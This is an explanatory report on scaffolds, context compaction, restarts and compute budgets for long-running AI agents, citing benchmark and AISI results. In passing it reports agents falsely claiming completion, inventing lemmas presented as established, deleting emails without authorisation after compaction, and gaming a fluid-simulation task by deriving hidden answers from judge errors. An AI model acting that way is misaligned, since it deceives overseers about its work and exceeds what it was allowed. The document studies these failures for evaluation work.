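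Using a better model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. This is probably because the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. The weaker models don't necessarily end up with better answers, since they start with more errors.

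The content of the feedback also matters. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested models on 2,000 answers with deliberately introduced faults. With feedback, the share of cases resolved rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. Every answer in this test had a fault, so despite the large model's high unaided score, the test couldn't measure how often a model spoils answers that were already right, which is the main danger in the arithmetic above.

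Even a bare verdict of right or wrong can help. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission added 9.3 percentage points without verdicts and 25.2 with them. The verdict didn't show what was wrong, so it probably helped mainly by showing the agent whether to keep looking. The 9.3 points also overstate self-correction, because they include right answers that the agent later replaced with wrong ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, agents that reached a right answer kept it. Those agents could run code, which gave them evidence about their answers that the agents on Humanity's Last Exam lacked.

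### Evolutionary search over scored candidates

Evolutionary search compares many drafts with one another, rather than comparing one draft with a standard as a critic does. It needs a score that can rank drafts even when none is good enough yet. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short programs, ran each one and scored the result. It kept the programs in a database and included some of the best in the prompt for new ones. In eight dimensions, it found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from short functions to whole programs. Neither system depends on a single line of revision, which can get stuck when every small change makes the current draft worse.

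The method can also improve the scaffold itself. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot and Baudart (2026) had a strong model propose new features for the software that connects an agent to Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They kept only those that improved smaller models' results. On separate test problems, the resulting tools beat two existing interfaces on success rate, cost and time with all four models tested.

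Proofs are harder to evolve than programs, because a proof either passes or fails and a near miss gets no score. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor to AlphaEvolve, supplies a substitute. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, explain how it works:

1. An agent writes a proof sketch, a Lean file that compiles but may leave some lemmas unproved.
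2. It can send those lemmas to AlphaProof, a specialised prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.
3. The sketch goes into a shared database.
4. Cheaper models compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the comparisons produce Elo ratings like those of chess players.
5. New agents start from earlier sketches, which the system chooses with the help of the ratings.
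6. The search ends when a sketch has no unproved lemmas and passes validation.

On Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits, AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas in a proof sketch. The agent judged the fourth too large and split it into smaller lemmas, all of which AlphaProof then proved. The full system solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. A plain loop later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

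The ratings are only models' opinions of unfinished work, and a sketch can earn a high rating without being close to a proof. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches from a sample of failed problems, they often found the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as established results. None of these sketches could pass as a solution, because the final check in Lean rejects any proof with an unproved lemma.

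## Keeping an attempt going for hours or days

A loop can use a large budget only if the agent keeps working, and many agents stop long before the budget runs out. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent ended the attempt itself, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. Other agents use up their budget but do nothing useful with the last part of it. The common causes leave signs in the record of the run:

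| What goes wrong | Sign in the record | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The context window fills | Input close to the model's limit, then an error or a hurried finish | Compaction, or a fresh session that starts from notes |
| The agent declares success | A final message that the work is complete, often just after a submission, with budget left | A check before the scaffold accepts the stop, or a restart with the time left |
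| The agent gives up | Claims that no improvement is possible, or replies without tool calls | A fresh session without the old conversation |
| The agent loops | The same output or error several times in a row | A detector that breaks the repetition, and a new approach |
| The agent loses the goal | Work on a different task, or a breach of an instruction, often just after a summary | A separate list of goals and rules, added back after every summary |

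### Agents that stop too early or too late

When agents ended their own AutoLab runs, they claimed the work was complete in 87% of cases and mentioned the time in only 3%. They tended to stop right after submitting work, even when it hadn't raised their score. Zheng and colleagues compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, so an agent's decision to stop is poor evidence that no further improvement is possible.

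Models often say they have completed a task when they haven't. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, models ended 279 runs by declaring the task complete, but only 41 of those runs had succeeded. An agent may also stop because it expects a person to reply. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task on which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, ran no experiments, and finished after about 65 seconds with "Ready for your next instruction".

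One remedy is a stop hook, scaffold code that runs when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work. Another is to let the agent stop, then use the remaining time for a new attempt. Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of restarts by replaying the recorded runs. Restarting whenever the agent quit added 4.4 points under the same time limit. Also restarting runs that had gone a fifth of the budget without a new best score lowered the result by 4.6 points. A stalled run was somewhat less likely to improve soon, but restarting it discarded everything it had built. The scaffold also has to keep the best submission, because returning the last attempt's final submission scored 7.7 points below a single run.

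These estimates come from recordings in which nobody made a stopped agent continue. The tasks also gave partial credit throughout, so the results may not apply to proofs, which get no partial credit.

The same evidence complicates detecting loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for identical outputs, repeated error messages and a score that has stopped rising. Identical outputs are a fairly reliable sign of a loop, and repeated answers ended most of McFadyen and colleagues' attempts on two benchmarks. A flat score is a much weaker sign, because an agent on a hard problem may make no visible progress for hours and then make some.

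On short tasks, agents often continue for too long instead. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In the successful runs of the two models they studied most closely, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was correct. Most of those steps were testing and rereading, which is reasonable for an agent that can't see the benchmark's tests. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent then broke the code and submitted an incorrect version.

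Stopping early also affects how models rank. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came sixth and seventh of the seven models in points gained per unit of time allowed, but first and second per unit of time worked. The second measure favours models that quit early, because progress is fastest at the start of a run. But the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early stretch. Restarts would have added 7.3 points for Gemini and 13.4 for GPT-5.5. *AutoLab* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, names persistence as the main predictor of success, but the scaffold could have supplied much of that persistence for these two models.

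### How compaction works

An agent that does keep going will eventually fill its context window. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe what OpenAI's Codex then does, and most popular agents work in a similar way:

1. The scaffold compares the length of the transcript with a threshold somewhat below the context window. If the window is 200,000 tokens and the threshold is 80%, compaction starts at 160,000, while the model still has room to write a summary.
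2. The scaffold sends the whole transcript to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the transcript. From then on, the model sees only the summary and whatever the agent adds after it.

When the transcript reaches the threshold again, the model summarises a text that already contains the first summary, so any detail left out of one summary is lost for the rest of the attempt. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Before summarising, Claude Code tries simpler measures, such as shortening long tool outputs.

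The scaffold usually keeps the full transcript on disk, but writing a fresh summary from it before every call would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per call, at the price and speed of Claude Fable 5.

A model can also end tasks too early when its context window is nearly full. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and that the company's engineers responded by adding context resets to the scaffold. Anthropic gives this as an example of how an assumption about a model can go out of date when a better model arrives.

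### What summaries lose

A summary written during compaction can keep the task but drop the rules for doing it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule a side constraint. The researchers asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the constraint. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the missing text was only part of the problem.

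In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long chats and agent transcripts, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. On 126 constraints that already appeared in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%. Results varied widely with the model and the material. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Some open models kept about 90% on transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Most of the summarising models were small, and two of the three kinds of transcript were made by joining shorter ones. A leading model that summarises its own work may well do better.

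As a remedy, they tested a separate list of constraints. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any constraints to the list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the inserted constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A rule against looking up the solution to a mathematical problem online is a constraint of this kind, and an agent that forgot it could invalidate the result.

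The list covers only what the user wrote, not what the agent has found out, such as which approaches failed and why. No summariser can keep all of that in a short text. Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise by treating compaction as one-way communication. One person reads the whole transcript and sends a single message of limited length to a colleague who hasn't read it. The colleague then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists have worked out how long the message must be for many types of question. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that achieves the same rate.

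For example, suppose an agent has listed the software packages a program uses, and someone later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. The second list could name any package, so the summary has to identify every package on the agent's list. If there are N packages, each name takes m bits, and there are far more possible names than packages used, the summary needs on the order of N × m bits, about as many as the list itself. If the agent only had to report how many packages there are, one number would be enough. A summary can therefore be short when its writer knows what the agent will need later, but in research the writer seldom knows this.

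The proof concerns the best possible summary, and real summaries can be much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. It produced summaries of about 1,800 characters describing the addresses in general terms. The model then answered 51% to 56% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it answered 2% wrongly. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries. This was one service on one unusual task, but agents in general should probably keep exact lists, proofs and test results in files, where they can look them up, and use the summary to record where the files are.

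### Notes, progress logs and handover

Once the important facts are in files, the scaffold can end a session and start another without losing the work. Anthropic describes an early version for building software. An initialiser agent turned the request into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, lists these files:

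- a list of features, with flags recording whether each one passes its tests;
- a progress file;
- a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code;
- a script that sets up the working environment.

A new session can rerun the tests to find out what works, so it doesn't have to trust its predecessor's account.

Starting a fresh session also removes the conversation in which the agent decided to stop. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of CORAL, a system that restarted its agents but had each one resume its old conversation. The agents were trying to speed up a program for graphics processors. They found their last improvement after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal and, when restarted, mostly repeated their decision to stop. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, they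 made no tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold that stores every candidate program and its measured result but doesn't keep any agent's conversation. An advisor agent reads a digest of these results and assigns experiments to parallel workers. Each worker starts every trial in a new session that contains the task, the worker's assignment and current program, and feedback on its last trial. The digest separates experiments that ran without improving the score from those that crashed, so that a programming error doesn't count as evidence against an idea.

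On an Anthropic task in which agents reduce the number of processor cycles a program takes, all three runs of this scaffold beat all nine runs of three rival systems. When Zhang and colleagues removed the isolation between workers, results worsened by only 5 to 11 cycles over a further 100 million tokens, but by 224 cycles over a full run of a billion, so a short test would have made the isolation look almost worthless. Most of the study's other comparisons rest on a single run per system, because one run can cost thousands of dollars.

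### Getting agents to use what they have

Fulcrum, a research group, tested in June 2026 whether general advice and changes to the scaffold could make an agent use more of its budget. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that made a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. The judge was also a model, and the agent could learn its preferences only by having it score sample poems. The budget ranged from 100 to 10,000 scores. Fulcrum ran each condition several times with each of five judges.

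Two additions to the prompt gave general encouragement. One told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. The other advised it to test very different hypotheses and to compare high-scoring poems with low-scoring ones. The first addition alone raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's normalised scale, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores. Agents with the longer prompt didn't ask for more scores, but thought more about each one.

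Fulcrum also tried four changes to the scaffold, with a budget of 10,000 scores:

- A "work harder" loop saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had exhausted its options and stopped asking for scores, on average with more than half the budget left.
- A submission gate told the agent that the final evaluation would open once it had used 95% of its scores. Agents used them up by having the judge score old prompts again in very large batches.
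- A handoff ended the session at each submission and gave a new agent the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.
- Frequent compaction replaced the older part of the transcript every 40,000 tokens.

Handoff and frequent compaction worked best. Handoff combined with the longer prompt roughly doubled the score at every budget. The two forced methods show that a scaffold can make an agent use up its budget without making it do useful work.

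The doubling holds when the methods receive the same number of scores, but not when they use the same amount of computation. In a test with 1,000 scores, the methods that reset the context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the longer prompt alone. They improved at about the same rate per token but continued for longer. All the experiments used one kind of task, and Fulcrum presents them as proof that such effects exist, not as an estimate of their size elsewhere. The most effective sentence in the prompt is hard to use on an open problem, because nobody can truthfully promise the agent that a solution exists. A general instruction to try really hard didn't help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among subagents.

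### Progress late in a run

Even an agent that works to the end makes most of its progress early. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. Recorded human effort averaged 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320 hours. The scaffold uses a stop hook and restarts agents after a crash. Agents can submit work to a separate judge throughout, and their score is their best so far, out of 100.

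| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Between 26% and 39% of the improvement after the second hour came in the last six hours. For Opus 4.8, doubling the time from 2 to 4 hours added 6.7 points, and doubling it from 6 to 12 added 3.2. For GLM-5.1, a weaker model, the same two doublings added 4.4 and 4.5 points, so its gains had not yet slowed as Opus 4.8's had.

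Zhu and colleagues fit the averages with the curve S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β), where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. The same formula also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the fit doesn't confirm the theory of learning that Zhu and colleagues offer to explain it.

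The averages hide long plateaus and sudden jumps on single tasks. In one run, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions while trying to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 52.3 to 59.7 between the fourth and fifth hours, then climbed slowly to 67.0 by the end. Stopping the run during the plateau before the fourth hour would have missed more than half of its total gain.

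Some of the late progress depends on what the agent retains. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, against 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch. On 42 tasks, a million-token context window raised scores by 5.8 points over a 200,000-token one after two hours, and by 4.4 after twelve. Fulcrum found that clearing the context helped, which seems to contradict these results. The results probably differ because everything that matters about a poem prompt fits in a few files, while an agent that rewrites thousands of lines of code needs much more of its history.

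Zhu and colleagues also used 14 tasks to test two ways of keeping agents on course. In goal mode, the agent sets itself a goal at the start and may mark it complete only after validating the work. In the "Ralph loop", the scaffold repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files, with a progress log to read and update. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 with the standard scaffold, 31.8 in goal mode and 27.6 in the Ralph loop. GPT-5.5's averages were almost equal, at 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4 respectively, but its scores on individual tasks differed widely in both directions. The Ralph loop raised its score on an advertising task from 77.0 to 97.3 and lowered it on a compiler task from 72.4 to 52.6.

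A long run also gives an agent more chances to exploit the scoring. While Zhu and colleagues were developing the tasks, one agent had to simulate fluid flow around a cylinder. It made more than 400 submissions, worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported, and scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such exploits, but a sudden late jump in score in another long run is a good reason to read what the agent submitted.

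## Setting the budget: how success grows with compute

Progress slows as a run goes on but seldom stops, so whoever sets the budget has to decide how much further progress is worth the extra compute. A score at one budget is little help with this decision, but a performance curve, which plots success against the compute allowed, shows how much success rose with each increase in the budget.

### Drawing the curve

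McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from one number per attempt: the total tokens used by the time the agent first submits a correct answer. The attempt counts as 0 at budgets below that number and as 1 from there on. The curve is the average over all attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is attempt i's final credit, and κᵢ is the token count at which the attempt first reaches that credit. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise.

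Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 1.5 and 7 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate therefore rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 1.5 million and 60% at 7 million. With a cap of 1 million, the evaluator would have reported 20%. One set of long runs thus gives a score for every smaller budget, though these scores are only approximate if the agent adjusts its pace to its budget.

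This curve can never fall, because a problem counts as solved once the agent gives a right answer, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore doesn't show any harm that extra compute does.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a success counts at a given limit only if the whole run fits within it. If a model keeps testing and rereading after it reaches the right answer, the success may therefore count only at a higher budget. On one set of security exercises, a model passed 50% within 125,000 tokens. On another set, raising a different model's limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

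### Measuring growth at the cap

To find out if a curve is still rising when the runs end, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling of tokens into percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 62% at 10 million tokens and 60% at 5 million, the growth is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. This model's growth is well above that, so 62% is a lower bound on what it could score with more tokens. At the same slope, it would reach about 69% at 100 million tokens, but the slope may not hold.

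The measure is sensitive to luck. With 12 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and gives a growth of 5.5, which is enough to make the curve look as if it is still rising. Luck can also hide real growth. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding in the last doubling, as in the example above, 60 attempts will contain no such success about 30% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the number of late successes along with the slope.

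### The AI Security Institute's study

These definitions come from AISI's June 2026 study. Its main experiment tested three successive releases from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same simple scaffold, with the same prompts, high reasoning effort and up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Compaction started at 130,000 tokens, and an agent could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether each submission was right and five without.

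McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at their own cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the rows comparable.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
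|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets produced only small gains on both HealthBench and TerminalBench, but for different reasons. On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual budget, and a budget more than 600 times larger brought almost no improvement. On TerminalBench, the cap was only 37% above the usual budget. The curve over that range was nearly as steep as on FrontierMath, and all six models' scores were still rising when the runs ended.

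The FrontierMath result is the least reliable. It comes from 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, and the gain varied widely between models (±11.0 points). For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit of 64,000 tokens counts only output, while the study also counts input. Its agents therefore reach 64,000 sooner, which makes the gain after that point look larger.

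The usual token budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates. TerminalBench's leaderboard limits time and SWE-Bench Pro's limits turns, so McFadyen and colleagues counted how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached those limits. The counts ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and the study used the top of each range as the baseline for measuring gains. Of the 61 sources the study reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

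The other two of the seven benchmarks test computer security. For these, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI runs, which brings the number of models to 12. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 20-hour simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and the other two had levelled off. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was probably stuck, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the 32 steps.

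AISI's own post about this research reports a larger gain than the table because it starts from a smaller budget. In the post, going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, while the table shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks. The table's gains are measured from the top of that range, after most of the improvement has happened. The post doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at the cap, which would imply about 41% at 1 million tokens if the post means percentage points, or 53% if it means a relative increase.

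### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve may be higher because the model solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is its success rate on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

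On the hacking exercises, a task of average difficulty was 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than of the oldest. Reliability, the success rate on tasks within reach, rose by 22 points, and the output tokens per solution fell by three-quarters. On TerminalBench, reach rose by 25 points and reliability by 15, and token use fell by a third. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

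A test with a low token budget can confuse efficiency with the range of tasks a model can solve. If two models can solve exactly the same tasks but one needs a quarter of the tokens, the efficient one will look more capable at 1 million tokens, and they will tie at 50 million. Conversely, if a newer model's main advantage is on tasks that need 20 million tokens, a test that stops at 1 million won't show it. Averages also hide losses. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

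### Cost per success

Someone paying for the runs may care more about the cost of a solution than about the highest success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

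Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts. With a cap of $1 each, two succeed, so a success costs about $50. With a cap of $5, 40 succeed at an average of $3 and 60 fail at $5, for a total of $420, or $10.50 per success. Raising the cap to $20 adds ten more successes at an average of $12, but the 50 failures now cost $1,000, for a total of $1,240, or about $25 per success.

AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks, where the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. That suits a customer who can pick which problems to give up on, but not an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do, since a $5 cap in the example misses a fifth of the successes. AISI solved about 8% of its tasks only after raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit,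 the average run cost about $10 and none reached $60, so most of the expense of such a test comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

The energy used per solved task can also fall suddenly as the budget grows. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gave an agent construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. The agent passed 1 of 48 runs, because it usually ran out of tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of 8 to 14, even though each run could use more tokens. In four control runs, the prompt still stated the lower limit while the scaffold enforced the higher one. All four passed, so the improvement came from the extra tokens, not from telling the agent about them.

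### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

A cliff like this seems normal when all runs are on similar problems. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) capped a model's output at many lengths and found that success was near zero below the length a solution needs, then rose steeply and leveled off. It treats the curve as the success rate with no cap multiplied by the probability that a solution fits in the budget.

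Success rises much more smoothly with budget across a whole benchmark than on a single task. On AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this trend through the curves of individual tasks. Successful runs on any one task use similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so each task's success rate follows its own S-shaped curve. If one task in ten becomes solvable at around 1 million tokens, another at 2 million, another at 4 million and so on, the average rises by 10 points with each doubling. The slope therefore depends on the designers' choice of tasks as well as on the model, and the trend must end once no tasks are left to become solvable.

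The narrow range also explains why many short attempts can't always replace a long one. If every successful run on a task needs about 5 million tokens, ten attempts of 500,000 tokens will all fail.

To forecast a long run from short ones, an evaluator has to treat runs that hit the step limit as censored, the statistical term for measurements that stopped too early. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) writes the observed number of steps as T̃ = min(T, C), where T is the number of steps the agent would need to succeed and C is the number it is allowed. If a run reaches C without success, the evaluator knows only that T is larger than C.

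Suppose ten runs at one task are capped at 1 million tokens and two succeed. The model may only ever solve this task 20% of the time, however many tokens it gets, or it may always succeed eventually but usually need more than a million. Both explanations fit the result, but at 50 million tokens the success rate would be 20% under the first and close to 100% under the second. The timing of the successes helps to separate them. Successes at 100,000 and 150,000 tokens suggest that the curve of success rate against tokens has already flattened, while successes at 900,000 and 950,000 suggest that the cap stopped the runs just as the curve began to rise. Two successes are too few to settle the question, so it helps to use data from other tasks on how wide a range of token counts such curves usually rise over.

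Runs that ended for a reason other than reaching the token limit need separate treatment. If the agent gave up or kept repeating an answer, counting the run as censored would wrongly assume that the agent would have kept searching with more tokens.

Jorgensen and colleagues report that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each are enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with five runs at each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, can use up to 26.75 billion. Predicting how far a new model will get is harder, because new models solve tasks that neither older models' results nor short runs predict. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep doing long runs, and AISI still lists forecasting from low-compute runs as an open question.

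### Human time and tokens

Before anyone has run an agent on a task, the best guide to the necessary budget may be how long the task would take a person. AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, and compared its token count with the time a skilled human needs. Tasks that take humans longer generally took more tokens, though with a lot of scatter.

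*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that when a Gemini model solved a planning puzzle correctly, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest possible plan, regardless of that plan's length. The wrong answers were often close in length to the longest outputs, which suggests that the model had reached its output limit.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which success falls to 80%. For the best models on its hacking exercises, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.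 One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. Over the year before the study, AISI's trend line for the best models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.

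The long horizons are rough estimates. AISI had earlier defended its cap of 2.5 million tokens by saying that, without it, the latest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Estimates at the long end also rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a figure of 14 hours depends heavily on those six.

A footnote in AISI's post also gives a rule of thumb: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on week-long work. The same footnote describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens are proportional to human time raised to that power, the two statements conflict. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an hour-long task should take between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. The rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many, which would require an exponent of about 1.7.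 Similarly, if an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, a 40-hour week of work should take between 13 and 40 million, not billions.

Loose wording could account for part of this, since "thousands" might mean 50,000. The two statements may also describe different things. The post plots the fewest tokens that produced a success on each task, while a planner wants to know how many an agent needs to succeed most of the time. AISI's 80% horizons are more relevant to the planner, and they imply a higher exponent. With 20 times the tokens, the horizon was 7 times as long, so the tokens needed grow as human time to the power of about 1.5. A power law through those two points gives about 1,600 tokens for a minute, 900,000 for an hour and 250 million for a 40-hour week. These figures are much closer to the rule of thumb, but two points support only a guess. The conflict remains for now, and AISI lists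 the technical work behind the footnote as forthcoming.

### MirrorCode

For tasks that would take a person weeks, measured cases are a better guide than either formula. Some come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs. It can run the original and read its documentation, but can't access the internet or see the source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden.

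Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the task is, strictly, still unsolved. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a human weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped this run after it had spent 4% of its total.

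One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI now allows each attempt on the leaderboard 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so it would cut off such a run today. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the benchmark's paper estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

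The originals are open-source programs that the models have probably seen in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of it. Epoch AI therefore doesn't think memorisation is the main explanation for the results, though it can't rule out some effect.

### Larger tasks or more compute per task

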